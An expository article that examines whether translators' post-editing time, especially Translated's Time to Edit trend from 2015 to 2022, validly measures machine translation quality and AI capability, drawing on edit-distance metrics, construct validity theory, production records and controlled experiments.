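# Human correction effort as a measure of AI capability

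## How correcting AI output became a measure of AI

Human correction effort is the time, physical editing and mental work it takes a person to check and fix an AI system's output. In 2022 Translated, a translation company in Rome, proposed it as a measure of progress in AI as a whole. The company reported in *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* that professional translators needed steadily less time to correct machine translations. If the trend held, they would soon spend no longer on a machine's draft than on a colleague's finished work, a point the company called the "singularity". The Next Web (2023) reported that correction took 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds by January 2023, and was projected to take 1 second around five years later.

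In most writing about AI, "singularity" means runaway growth in machine intelligence. The company's definition is far more modest and at least measurable, because it compares two checking times. Whether a falling correction time supports any claim about AI in general depends on what that time reflects, a question translation researchers were studying long before 2022.

### Post-editing and its three kinds of effort

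Post-editing is translators' term for correcting a machine-made draft until it meets a required standard. The "post" dates from the early days of machine translation, when a customer sent a text to the system, waited for the translation and edited it afterwards. According to O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, the translator has to understand both the source sentence and the machine's proposal, identify any errors, work out how to fix them, and then make the fix.

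How much work post-editing takes depends on the required standard. Light post-editing aims only at a comprehensible text, while full post-editing aims at something comparable to a human translation. In one of O'Brien's examples, a draft says that teachers "could be training" to bring foreign languages into "early learn settings". Full post-editing requires two quick fixes, but a translator following the guidelines for light post-editing would probably change nothing, because the meaning is clear enough. A figure for correction effort therefore means little without the instructions the corrector followed.

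The usual vocabulary for this labour comes from Krings, in *Repairing Texts*, a book based on experiments from 1989 and 1990 in which people post-edited on paper in front of a camera. Krings distinguished three kinds of effort, and Vieira (2015), in *Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, quotes the original definitions:

- Temporal effort is "the time necessary to free machine-translated text of its deficiencies".
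- Technical effort is the physical part of the job, such as deleting and inserting text.
- Cognitive effort is the type and extent of the mental processing that a person must activate to put a given deficiency right.

In Krings's account, mental and physical work together determine how long correction takes, but the two don't simply add up. Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie point out in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing* that people think while they type, and that the thinking may slow the typing, pause it or leave it unaffected. Mental work also goes on when the corrector presses no key and changes nothing, as Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver (2023) note in *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort*. A translator may also plan a change and then drop it, which takes time but leaves no trace in the finished text.

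Researchers can record temporal and technical effort fairly easily with a clock and a keystroke logger, but they have to measure cognitive effort indirectly. Moorkens lists the main methods in *Eye tracking as a measure of cognitive effort for post-editing*: think-aloud protocols (people describe their thoughts as they work), pauses in typing and, increasingly, eye tracking.

Krings wanted to compare the effort of post-editing with that of translating from scratch, which is a question about the translator's work. O'Brien explicitly extends the use of effort to judging the machine, arguing that a worse draft will need more changes and time, so post-editing effort can serve as a form of quality evaluation. Lacruz and colleagues make the same connection from the translator's side, writing that for any individual post-editor, quality is highest when that person's effort is least.

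The restriction to an individual matters because editors can spend more or less effort than a draft requires. Lacruz and colleagues separate the cognitive demand that a draft imposes from the cognitive effort that somebody spends on it. Vieira draws much the same distinction, noting that a very conscientious editor may work hard on a text that needed only light editing, while an uncritical one may pass over errors in a text that should have been indistinguishable from human work. Clocks and keystroke loggers record the editor's effort, although the quality of the draft shows in the demand it imposes.

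### Edit distance, HTER and BLEU

A cheaper approach leaves the person out and compares the texts. Edit distance is the amount of change between a draft and its corrected version. Its basic form, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ characters of draft $a$ and the first $j$ characters of corrected version $b$, then

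$$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\,\}$$

with $d(i,0)=i$ and $d(0,j)=j$. The square bracket equals 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. "Drink" and "drunk" are at distance 1. O’Brien's longer example, from "He drinks" to "He is drinking", comes to 6: three insertions for "is" and its space, one substitution at the end of "drinks", and two more insertions to finish the "-ing".

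Translation researchers more often count words. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) introduced Translation Edit Rate (TER), the number of edits needed to turn a machine translation into a human reference translation, divided by the length of that reference (or the average length, if there are several). Inserting, deleting or substituting a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a run of words, whatever its length or the distance. Punctuation marks count as words. TER can be high even when a sentence is fluent and has nearly the right meaning. In the paper's example, the machine wrote "the Saudis" where the reference had "Saudi Arabia", put "this week" in a different place and left out the word "American" from the name of a newspaper. That makes 4 edits over 13 words, a TER of 31%.

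Their remedy was human-targeted TER, or HTER. A fluent speaker edits the machine's draft until it reads well and carries the right meaning, and this corrected version becomes the reference:

$$\text{HTER}=\frac{\text{insertions}+\text{deletions}+\text{substitutions}+\text{shifts}}{\text{words in the corrected version}}$$

The score's denominator varies between papers. Snover and colleagues divided by the average length of the existing reference translations, so that annotators could not lower the score by writing long corrections. Lacruz and colleagues divided by the length of the machine's draft. These lengths are usually close, so the choice probably matters little.

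The numerator raises a bigger problem. It is the smallest number of edits that would turn the draft into the final text, and people often make more. As Lacruz and colleagues observe, if a translator starts a change and then restores the original, the HTER is zero, even though the translator has thought and typed. Snover and colleagues also coached their annotators to make as few edits as possible, because they would otherwise have no reason to look for the acceptable version closest to the draft. Translators on ordinary paid jobs have had no such coaching, so the HTER a company computes from its finished jobs can include changes the draft didn't need.

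BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), for years the standard automatic score in machine translation, compares a draft with one or more human reference translations, so no one has to correct the draft. A program counts how many of the draft's runs of one to four words also appear in a reference, and lowers the score if the draft is shorter than the reference. A good translation that uses different words from the reference gets a poor score.

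### What a recorded time contains

Translated preferred time to all of these. Its metric, Time to Edit (TTE), is the number of seconds a professional spends checking and correcting a machine-translated segment, divided by the number of source words. The company's argument was that one wrong character can take a translator a long time to understand and put right, and that edit distance and BLEU would both overrate such a draft. This seems correct. But a recorded time is a sum of quite different things:

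$$T = T_{\text{reading}} + T_{\text{diagnosis}} + T_{\text{repair}} + T_{\text{optional}} + T_{\text{interruption}}$$

(In practice the parts overlap, so the equation is an aid to thought and nobody could fill it in exactly.)

Reading and checking take time even when nothing is wrong. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives one second per word as the TTE of a translation that needs no editing, so Translated's trend line approaches one second per word rather than zero. Diagnosis means working out what is wrong and what would be right, and it covers only the errors that the corrector notices. Repair is mostly typing. Optional changes are edits made from preference to a draft that was already acceptable; O'Brien counts resisting them among the skills of a good post-editor. Correction time can also include interruptions, such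 as a phone call taken with the segment still open. Translated dropped sentences that took more than ten seconds per word because such times suggest "interruptions and/or unusually high complexity", though the time alone doesn't show which.

Diagnosis and repair are the parts that depend most directly on the errors in the draft. So average TTE could fall because drafts got better, but also because translators skimmed, got faster software or stopped polishing sentences that were already fine.

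Two invented drafts show how much correction time and edit distance can differ. Both drafts and their source sentences are 20 words long, and the translator needs 20 seconds to read and check each draft. The first, from a contract, reads "The supplier may not terminate the agreement if the customer fails to pay an undisputed invoice within thirty calendar days." The "not" is wrong. The English is grammatical with or without it, so the translator spends a minute working out from the source clause who may do what, then two seconds deleting the word. The second, from a parts list, reads "The kit contains screws bolts washers nuts hinges brackets clamps and a printed guide to assembling the shelf at home." It lacks six commas, which take two seconds each to insert.

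| | Contract, one wrong "not" | Parts list, six missing commas |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 82 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Time to Edit | 4.1 seconds per word | 1.6 seconds per word |
| HTER (punctuation counts as words) | 1/20 = 5% | 6/27 = 22% |
| Levenshtein distance | 4 characters | 6 characters |
| BLEU against the corrected version | about 87 out of 100 | about 53 out of 100 |

The parts list took far less time to correct than the contract, but the contract's HTER is less than a quarter of the parts list's, and the other two text comparisons also favour the contract. Anyone who had to rely on the contract would trust correction time over the text comparisons here. In such cases, it is useful to distinguish mechanical errors from transfer errors, as Lacruz and colleagues do. A corrector can fix a mechanical error, such as a missing comma, without looking at the source, but must consult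 the source to fix a transfer error. They expected transfer errors to be more mentally demanding.

Now suppose the translator reads the contract sentence, finds it fluent and misses the "not". The recorded time is 20 seconds, or one second per word, and the HTER is zero. Translated associates one second per word with a perfect translation, but this draft contains the same error as before, which reverses the supplier's right to terminate.

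### Construct validity and the four inferences

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the property that its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the idea for traits that can't be observed directly, such as anxiety. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. It isn't enough to conclude that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Ruling that out takes other evidence, such as whether the scores also correlate with ratings of tenseness and whether they are unrelated to career aims.

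Correction time has the same two uses, forecasting workload and measuring AI capability. An agency can estimate how many hours next month's jobs will take by projecting its own past times forward, without a theory of translation quality or intelligence. The claim about a singularity, however, needs construct validity, meaning evidence that correction time measures AI capability.

Cronbach and Meehl also explain how people can come to trust a new measure more than the judgement they first checked it against, as they came to trust the thermometer over the sense of touch. So sometimes disagreeing with people's ratings of translations doesn't by itself discredit TTE. But the thermometer had a lot of other support. Observers agreed on its readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and physicists eventually had a theory of why mercury expands.

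In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane recommends writing out every inference that leads from a score to a claim, with its assumptions, and then judging how plausible each one is. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this to machine learning and repeat Kane's point that one failed inference may undermine the whole argument. Often the sensible response is to narrow the claim. For instance, they conclude that scores on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, can support claims about which model classifies images better, but that claims about absolute error rates on other images are much weaker. Claims based on correction time might need to be narrowed in a similar way.

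Judging AI capability from correction time takes four inferences: from the recorded time to the effort the draft required, from that effort to the draft's quality, from quality to the system's ability at the task, and from ability at the task to general capability. The evidence below tests these inferences.

Recorded time can represent required effort only if correctors find the errors and mostly leave acceptable wording alone. Overlooking an error, such as a missing "not", makes the recorded time too low, while unnecessary edits make it too high. The correctors' instructions, skill and software also have to stay comparable over time.

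Even a perfect record of the effort required to correct drafts would measure quality only if worse drafts took more effort to fix. They often do, but a wrong digit in a drug dosage could kill a patient and takes only a second to retype once someone has compared it with the source, while a clumsy idiom may do no harm and take minutes to fix. Effort also depends on the source text, since a dense legal clause takes longer to check than a hotel listing even if both drafts are flawless.

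The quality of drafts indicates a system's translation ability only if the drafts are a fair sample of the task, which in commercial data depends on the languages and jobs the company includes. The quality also has to come from the system itself. O'Brien explains that adaptive machine translation systems learn in real time from the translator's edits, so a later draft may owe some of its quality to the person who is about to correct it. Claiming that a system matches people also requires a human baseline, in this case the time the same professionals take to check a competent translator's work. Translated's definition of the singularity includes a comparison of this kind.

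The step to general capability is the most ambitious, and Translated argued for it directly. The company considers natural language the most complex problem in AI and believes translation cannot work without an accurate model of reality. It also said that many researchers regard solving translation as the closest thing to artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do almost any mental work a person can). This argument rests on the nature of the task, and someone could find it attractive and still want evidence. In a December statement, Translated (2022) moves from "singularity in artificial intelligence" to "singularity in translation" within a few sentences, as though they were the same thing.

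There are standard ways to check whether the time translators spend correcting AI output measures AI capability more generally. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes convergent and discriminant validity, which together mean that a test's results should correlate with those of tests of similar things, and only with those. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an AI capability as something that can't be measured directly and has to be inferred from a pattern of scores. For correction time, researchers would check whether systems whose translations need less fixing also do better at, say, mathematics and programming, and whether that still holds among systems that write equally fluent prose. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) raises the prior question of whether the scores of frontier AI systems reflect one underlying capability. If they reflect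 several that can advance separately, correction times could fall because AI translation had actually improved and still be weak evidence about other capabilities.

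## Production records of translators' editing time

Translation companies routinely time their translators because time largely determines what a job costs. Their records cover far more correction work than any laboratory could arrange. One company, Translated, has records of over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers using Matecat, its web-based program for translators.

### Translated's case

Earlier announcements of human-level machine translation relied on much weaker evidence. *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a defence of the data by ModernMT, which makes Translated's own engine, says these announcements were typically based on non-professionals' judgments of a few hundred news sentences, plus an automatic score such as BLEU. Professional translators then tried the systems on other kinds of text and were disappointed.

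The translation company Translated timed professionals on paid jobs with real deadlines. The texts ranged from literature to technical documents and included transcribed speech, which machines still translated badly. Editing times measure usefulness directly, because an agency saves money when an expert spends less time correcting a draft, whatever the draft's BLEU score. Averaging over so many sentences nearly cancels out random disruptions such as a phone call or a tired afternoon, but a bias that affects most of the sentences would remain at any sample size.

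Average Time to Edit (TTE) fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 by the end of 2022. MultiLingual magazine gave a figure of about 3 seconds for 2017, and Warner, in *The Great Gap*, a longer feature for the same magazine, gave well over 3 for 2014. These figures fit a steady fall of roughly 0.2 seconds a year, or over 40% in all. The steadiness surprised Translated, which had expected a sudden drop whenever a new type of engine arrived. It attributes this to translators choosing when to switch, which spread the effect of each new engine over time.

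The fall is too large and regular to be chance. Machine translation moved from statistical to neural systems between 2015 and 2022, so better drafts very likely explain much of the fall. How much they explain depends on which edits the company counted and what else changed in those years.

### Leaving out the sentences that needed no edits

Translated removed all sentences that translators left unedited, saying that they "don't provide information about TTE". But a draft that needs no correction is the best result a machine can achieve, so an average that excludes such drafts can miss a large improvement.

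Suppose that all sentences are equally long, that checking an unedited one takes 1 second per word, and that edited ones average 3. The engine then improves, and the share of unedited sentences rises from 20% to 60%. The average over all sentences falls from

$$0.2\times 1+0.8\times 3=2.6 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.6\times 1+0.4\times 3=1.8$$

seconds per word. The filtered average stays at 3, as if nothing had happened.

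The average editing time for edited sentences alone could even rise as the engine improves. Suppose half of the edited sentences need light repairs at 2 seconds per word and the other half need heavy ones at 4. If the engine learns to translate all the sentences in the first group correctly, only the second group remains in the filtered data. The filtered average then rises from 3 to 4 seconds per word, while the average over all sentences falls from 2.6 to 2.2.

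So the rule probably understates progress, which supports Translated's claim. But if translators began making trivial changes to sentences they would once have left alone, those quick edits would enter the data and lower the average even if the machine had not changed.

Unedited sentences are worth treating separately because their recorded editing times can be misleading. *Insights from Gathering MT Productivity Metrics at Scale* (Kirchner, 2020) describes records that Dell collected from its translation suppliers between 2017 and 2020. In a year of English-to-German work, translators left 1,890 of the machine's segments (usually sentences) unchanged, about 12% of the total. For 1,389 of them, the software logged no time, apparently because translators had approved them without opening them. Counting those at zero seconds would make the machine look better than it is. Publishing the unedited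 share next to the average would be better than dropping every unedited sentence.

### The one-second baseline

The same rule creates a mismatch between Translated's machine series and its human baseline of 1 second per word. The baseline is for translations that need no editing, but the machine series includes only sentences that were edited. If a machine translated 99 of 100 sentences perfectly, its TTE would depend entirely on the other one. The baseline looks about right. Dell's translators opened 501 of the unchanged segments, and according to Kirchner these averaged 7 words and took 8 seconds, or 1.1 seconds per word.

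Real translations by colleagues also contain errors. In 2022, Translated counted about 50 errors per thousand words in raw machine translation, about 10 in text that a top translator had reviewed, and 5 after a second review. Ten errors per thousand words is roughly one error in every seven 15-word sentences. The company's accounts disagree on whether the colleague's translation used for comparison needs editing. Its main report specifies a translation that doesn't need any, whereas ModernMT describes colleagues' work that "may or may not require editing".

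A like-for-like comparison would treat both in the same way. Suppose that checkers leave 85% of a colleague's sentences alone, and that the times per word are the same as before:

| | Sentences left unedited | Average over all sentences | Average over edited sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier machine drafts | 20% | 2.6 seconds per word | 3 seconds per word |
| Later machine drafts | 60% | 1.8 | 3 |
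| A colleague's translations | 85% | 1.3 | 3 |

Over all sentences, the colleague is still ahead, but the machine has closed most of the gap. Among edited sentences, there is no visible difference. Translated in effect compares a machine figure from the last column with a human figure of 1, which makes the machine look further behind than it is. With these numbers, a machine could match the colleague exactly and still have a published TTE of 3.

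### The other data rules

Translated's upper limit of 10 seconds per word allows two and a half minutes for a 15-word sentence. The limit removes coffee breaks, but it also removes time that translators spent looking up a term or puzzling over a clause, which is effort that TTE should capture.

Ten seconds is a strict limit even by Translated's own standards. Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti's 2012 field test, *Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation*, kept everything from 0.5 to 30 seconds per word. Trombetti is Translated's chief executive. Matecat's *Quality report*, a guide for the program's users, gives an upper limit of 25 seconds for a related measure of how much translators edit.

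Evidence is mixed on how much such limits matter. Phrase, another translation platform, drops segments that take over 30 seconds in total and found that this barely affects its larger datasets. Kirchner found a substantial effect in Dell's records. German machine drafts took 76% longer to edit than similar past translations from a translation memory, but only 25% longer when segments open for more than a minute were excluded. Translated reports its trend for only one limit. If very slow edits were more common in 2015, when drafts were worse, the limit removed more of the early data and made the decline look smaller than it was.

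The company kept only sentences with no match in the translation memory. This is sensible because a match would supply part of the answer, but it means TTE measures only part of a translator's work. In Dell's post-editing jobs, new text made up about 10% of the words, and translation memories supplied the rest.

The language rule is harder to defend if the aim is to measure AI. Translated kept English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, which have a great deal of data and "proven MT efficiency". It chose them partly because machines already translate them well, so the results can't support conclusions about languages in general. Marco Trombetti, the chief executive, accepted this limit when he told The Next Web that for some rare languages the singularity "may never come".

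The data also exclude large customers' jobs, which use heavily customised engines and translation memories and have a much better time to edit (TTE) than average. Leaving them out makes the published TTE more conservative but the sample less representative of the company's work. Outsiders also can't check whether the mix of smaller jobs stayed the same over the seven years.

TTE also depends on who does the editing. Software called T-Rank picks a translator for each job using over 30 factors, including past performance, subject expertise and punctuality. If T-Rank got better at finding people who work quickly, or if the same people got quicker with practice, TTE would fall even with identical drafts. Editors given the same text differ enough in speed for this to matter.

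Finally, translators chose their own engine, and the available engines changed over time. The data from 2015 and 2016 come from Google's statistical system. Later data come from Google's neural system and then, from 2018, increasingly from ModernMT, which adapts to corrections during a job. Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) gives an example of this kind of adaptation in the company's current engine, which uses "tap" from the fifth segment onwards after a translator changes "click" to "tap" in the fourth. According to ModernMT, translators used machine translation only when it was useful. That makes the work more natural, but it may keep some of the worst drafts out of the data.

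It's unclear whether the 2 billion edits were counted before or after this filtering. The difference could be large, because much lighter rules removed about 30% of the words in the 2012 field test.

### The company's reply on software and final quality

Translated considered two other explanations for the fall in TTE, improvements to Matecat and changes in the quality of the finished translations, and concluded that both had a negligible influence. It argued that Matecat's effect was of a smaller order of magnitude than a typical TTE, and that the time spent on perfect translations had stayed stable. It also reported no significant change in errors per thousand words in the finished translations.

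Errors in the finished work are a good check on whether translators had started skimming. Skimming should have increased errors, unless the people counting them had also become less careful. The company also restricted the sample to jobs that translators had delivered at a high standard.

The argument about software is weaker, because the relevant comparison is with the decline in TTE rather than its level. A tenth of a 2-second TTE is 0.2 seconds, about a year's worth of decline. Stable times for perfect translations suggest that reading and moving around the program got no faster. But the software may still have improved in ways that help only when a translator changes something, such as quicker ways to look up a term or place formatting tags.

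Some evidence favours the company. Federico and colleagues estimated that differences in screen layout and in the use of mouse or keyboard could affect editing time by half a second per segment. That is about 0.03 seconds per word for a 15-word sentence, far too little to explain a fall of 1.5 seconds. But layout is only one aspect of the software, and ModernMT describes the productivity gains as "highly dependent on the operational efficiency of the overall translation production infrastructure", which suggests that the software's influence is not negligible.

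The reply also leaves out a change in translators' habits. Translated's *Reducing Post-Editing Time While Getting More from Machine Translation* warns customers that TTE can stay high because an editor is "unnecessarily rewriting accurate text", and recommends training to prevent it. If translators gradually learned to leave good wording alone, TTE would fall and the error rate would stay the same, even if the machine had not improved.

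### No comparable figures after 2022

Translated does not appear to have published a comparable TTE series for 2023 to 2026, though it still promotes the metric. Its *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* mentions a linear decline in TTE lasting over a decade. Translated's *Time to Edit (TTE)* presents seconds per word as the new standard for translation quality but gives no current value. It describes the singularity as the point where TTE approaches zero, though TTE cannot reach zero while a translator still reads the text.

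The company now mostly reports its progress in other units. Translated's *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024), published when the company launched its Lara model in November 2024, still defined the singularity by checking time and gave 2025 as the expected date, but its evidence was about errors and rankings. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* charts progress towards "language singularity" in errors per thousand words, based on chats, customer reviews and product descriptions. This test is better than the TTE series in one respect, because it has a proper human baseline. Professionals translated the same material without machine help, and reviewers marked the errors without knowing who or what had produced each translation.

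Translated's *The Power of Languages* gives Lara's error rate as 2.4 per thousand words, while the company reported 50 for machine translation in 2022. The two counts almost certainly aren't on the same scale. If they were, machine translation would have improved twentyfold in about two years, and Lara's raw output would have half as many errors as text that had been through two professional reviews. Translated's *Translation Quality Benchmarks*, which postdates Lara's launch, also still puts machine translation at around 50 errors per thousand words before editing. Some of the improvement may well be real, since Lara is a large language model built for translation.

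The other new measure is an approval rate. In the first Lara assessment, three professionals voted on each translation of 300 English sentences into nine languages, and a translation passed if at least two thought it suitable for professional use. Lara's translations passed 65% of the time, and its rivals' passed 54% to 58% of the time. The company expected the singularity within about a year at that point, though about a third of Lara's translations failed its own test.

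Translated used a similar vote in July 2026, when Lara 3 had the highest approval rate in a comparison with Google Translate, DeepL, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither test can extend the trend line from 2015 to 2022, because votes don't record editing times and the 2026 comparison included no human translations. Translated also trained Lara 3 against an automatic judge that the company built from its knowledge of how professional reviewers correct translations. This training would probably improve reviewers' approval in particular, perhaps more than accuracy.

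### Independent records from Dell and TranslateMedia

Other companies' records mostly support Translated's trend. Kirchner's trend line for post-editing speed across nine languages at Dell rises from 1,050 to 1,300 words an hour between January 2018 and November 2019. This is equivalent to a fall from 3.4 to 2.8 seconds per word, close to Translated's figures for the same years. Dell moved from statistical to neural engines over this period, and editing fell from 25 to 20 characters per hundred.

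Results for individual languages were less consistent. In the less demanding of Dell's two quality tiers, translators made 48% fewer edits to Korean drafts by the end of 2019 than in mid-2018, but worked 7% more slowly. Kirchner took the monthly ups and downs as a sign that speed depends on several things besides machine translation quality.

*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) uses a much larger set of records, from the company TranslateMedia. The records cover 90 million words, 879 linguists and 11 language pairs from January 2019 to mid-June 2021. The linguists translated over 66 million of these words in the ordinary way and post-edited nearly 24 million. Unlike Translated's TTE series, these records therefore allow a comparison between post-editing and human translation.

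On average, post-editing was 66% faster. A gain in speed is always larger than the corresponding saving in time, and in this case the same text would take about 40% less time:

$$1-\frac{1}{1.66}\approx 0.40$$

The results behind the average vary widely between languages. Post-editing was 130% faster than human translation from French to English, but 7% slower from English to Swedish, even though linguists post-edited over a million words in that pair. Swedish isn't among the six languages in Translated's data.

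The middle half of TranslateMedia's post-editing jobs ran at 530 to 1,440 words an hour, or 6.8 to 2.5 seconds per word. Translated's averages for those years were between about 2 and 3 seconds, near the fast end of this range. This doesn't show that Translated had better engines, because TranslateMedia's texts were mostly marketing and its figures include the kind of slow jobs that Translated's 10-second rule would remove some of. TranslateMedia also measured time differently. Its software deleted the whole of any pause that reached two minutes, including time the linguist had spent on research.

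TranslateMedia also timed the second linguist, who revised every finished translation. For human translations, the middle half of revision jobs ran at 1,200 to 3,870 words an hour, or 3.0 to 0.9 seconds per word, so most of the range is above Translated's 1-second baseline. These times match Translated's definition of the singularity more closely than that baseline does, because they cover checking and correcting a colleague's real work, errors included.

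Results like these can depend on whether they are measured in words per hour or in time per word. If one job is done at 500 words an hour and another of equal length at 1,500, the average speed is 1,000 words an hour, which converts to 3.6 seconds per word. But the jobs took 7.2 and 2.4 seconds per word, an average of 4.8. The two averages differ because fast jobs get extra weight when speeds are averaged and slow jobs get extra weight when times are averaged. In Terribile's data, post-editing was much more variable than human translation when measured in words per hour, but less variable when measured in hours per thousand words.

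A few very fast jobs can therefore decide the result, as happened with English to Polish. With all jobs included, post-editing was 18% faster than human translation. Without statistical outliers, it was about 4% slower, at 520 words an hour against 544. Terribile identified outliers with a standard rule that flags values far outside the middle half of the data. The fastest Polish job ran at 9,721 words an hour, close to the limit for just reading the source and the translation, yet the linguist had changed about a fifth of the text, so the record must be wrong. Terribile could not determine whether two other outliers, at 2,378 and 1,709 words an hour, were genuine.

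Terribile concludes that post-editing was counterproductive in the 89% of Polish jobs that weren't outliers. This slightly overstates the result, because an average for those jobs doesn't show that each one was slower. Still, whether machine translation appeared to help depended on how the outliers, 11% of the jobs, were handled. That makes it more troubling that Translated has shown its trend under only one cut-off.

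TranslateMedia's records also show that editing time is only loosely related to the number of edits. Terribile measured the link with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of jobs and runs from −1 (the more heavily edited job is always slower) to +1 (always faster). For edits to machine drafts, tau was −0.37. Ignoring ties, this means the more heavily edited job was slower in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When edits to translation-memory matches and repeated sentences were included, tau was only −0.19, or about 60% of pairs. Similarly, in Dell's records, French machine drafts needed 19% fewer character changes than translation-memory matches rated 75% to 84% similar to the new text, but took 9% longer to edit.

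This supports Translated's view that edit distance is a poor substitute for time. It also means that much of the variation in time comes from factors other than the amount of editing, such as the difficulty of the source text or the linguist's habits, which are not properties of the machine.

### What records can't show without random assignment

At TranslateMedia, project managers and clients jointly chose which jobs to post-edit, based partly on how well machines handled that kind of text. The texts they chose were typically well structured and often repetitive, so they may have been easier to translate anyway. The linguists differed too, since only 22% of those who translated in the ordinary way also did post-editing.

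Revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited translations than on human ones, although the pay and the required quality were the same. Terribile suggests that revisers may have taken less care over work they saw as inferior, or that the post-edited translations were better, possibly because the source texts were easier. If easier texts explain the whole 38% and speed up the first stage by the same factor, the gain from machine translation itself would be about 20% instead of 66%, because 1.66/1.38 is roughly 1.2. Both assumptions are strong and the true figure is probably higher, but the records don't rule out 20%.

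Translated's trend has the same weakness, because the mix of texts may have changed over time. If hotel listings always took 1.5 seconds per word to correct and contracts always took 4, the average would depend only on the share of each. An increase in listings from 20% of the words in 2015 to 80% in 2022 would lower it from 3.5 to 2.0 seconds per word, exactly the reported decline, without any improvement in machine translation. Such a large shift is unlikely, and Dell's records suggest real progress. But a smaller shift, together with somewhat faster translators and better software, could account for part of the fall, and more edits wouldn't help separate these causes.

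Translated could randomly assign a small share of each day's sentences to an engine from 2016 and measure how long today's translators take to correct its drafts. It could also include some unlabelled translations by colleagues, to provide a human baseline from the same translators on the same jobs.

In a 2012 field test by Federico and colleagues, twelve professionals translated the first half of a set of documents with only a translation memory, and the second half with suggestions from Google Translate as well. They saved 27% of their time on average with the suggestions. But everyone worked in that order, so some of the saving may have come from growing familiarity with the documents.

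## Experiments that vary the machine draft

An experiment can separate the effect of better drafts from the effects of easier texts and faster translators, which Translated's records can't do. Researchers run the same source texts through several translation engines, divide the drafts among professional translators and time the corrections. If correction time reflects the quality of the draft, drafts from better engines should take less time to correct.

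### Nine weakened engines in 2016

Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, built nine English-to-Spanish engines that differed only in how much text they were trained on. The largest training set had 14.7 million sentence pairs, and each of the others was half the size of the one before, down to 57,000. BLEU scores fell from 30.4 to 24.9 out of 100 as the training sets shrank. All nine engines were phrase-based statistical systems, which assemble translations from short stored phrases. Neural systems have since replaced them.

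Nine professional translators each corrected four news texts of about 650 words to full, human-like quality. Each translator worked on every source sentence once and saw roughly the same amount of output from each engine, so one fast translator could not make a particular engine look good.

Correcting a draft took 4.06 seconds per word for the best engine and 5.03 for the worst. In a linear fit to the nine averages, correction time falls by 0.16 seconds per word (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.21), or 3–4%, for each additional BLEU point. The fit accounts for 83% of the variation among the averages.

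This is good evidence that better drafts save time, but the effect was small compared with the differences between translators. Average correction time ranged from 2.86 to 6.36 seconds per word across translators, a spread of 3.5 seconds, compared with a spread of 1 second across engines. Giving an engine over 250 times as much training text cut correction time by 19%, whereas replacing the slowest translator with the fastest would have cut it by 55%.

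Slow translators didn't always change more of the draft. The slowest changed relatively little but left the editing program over 100 times per text, probably to look things up. Two others finished with almost the same HTER, about 50%, but one took 6.29 seconds per word and the other 2.98. The slower one made more than twice as many insertions and deletions, apparently rewriting passages before settling on a version.

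Correction time also seems to have understated how bad the weakest drafts were. After correction, 24% of the sentences from the weakest engine still fell below a common industry threshold for quality, compared with 11% from the strongest, though most differences between engines on this measure were small enough to be due to chance. Correcting every sentence to the same standard would presumably have widened the gap in correction time between the two engines.

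At 0.16 seconds per BLEU point, the 1.5-second fall in Translated's figures would require an improvement of about 9 points. Engines may well have improved by that much between 2015 and 2022. But the calculation assumes that a BLEU point saves as much time with neural drafts as with phrase-based ones, and the next large experiment gave little support for that.

### Thirteen neural engines, a human translation and an empty draft

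In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) used 13 neural engines, most of them close to the best available at the time. The engines produced Czech drafts of eight English documents, 99 segments in all, from news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. Eleven engines, M01 to M11, were trained with the same general recipe, and most of these differed mainly in how long they were trained. Google and Microsoft supplied the other two. The drafts' BLEU scores ran from 25 to 38. Most were near the top because agencies usually choose among engines of similar quality, and the study was meant to reflect that.

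The experiment also had a condition with an existing human translation, which looked just like the machine drafts on screen, and one with an empty draft, where the translator had to start from scratch.

Fifteen professional post-editors each edited all eight documents, with each document coming from a different engine or from one of the two extra conditions. Seventeen professional reviewers then revised the edited documents. The table gives some of the post-editors' times. Similarity measures how much the character sequences in the draft and the corrected version overlap, and identical texts score 1.

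| Draft | BLEU | Similarity to corrected version | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | 0.90 | 3.17 |
| M08 | 36.4 | 0.77 | 4.10 |
| Google | 37.6 | 0.80 | 4.52 |
| M01 | 25.4 | 0.65 | 5.13 |
| Empty draft | – | – | 6.00 |
| M10 | 37.4 | 0.77 | 6.45 |
| M11 | 37.4 | 0.80 | 8.01 |
| M06 | 35.7 | 0.77 | 8.25 |

Drafts from better engines fairly consistently needed fewer changes, but correction time didn't follow the same pattern. Engine M01 had by far the lowest BLEU score, yet post-editors corrected its drafts faster than they translated from scratch. M10 and M11 scored 12 points higher, but correcting their drafts took longer than translating from scratch.

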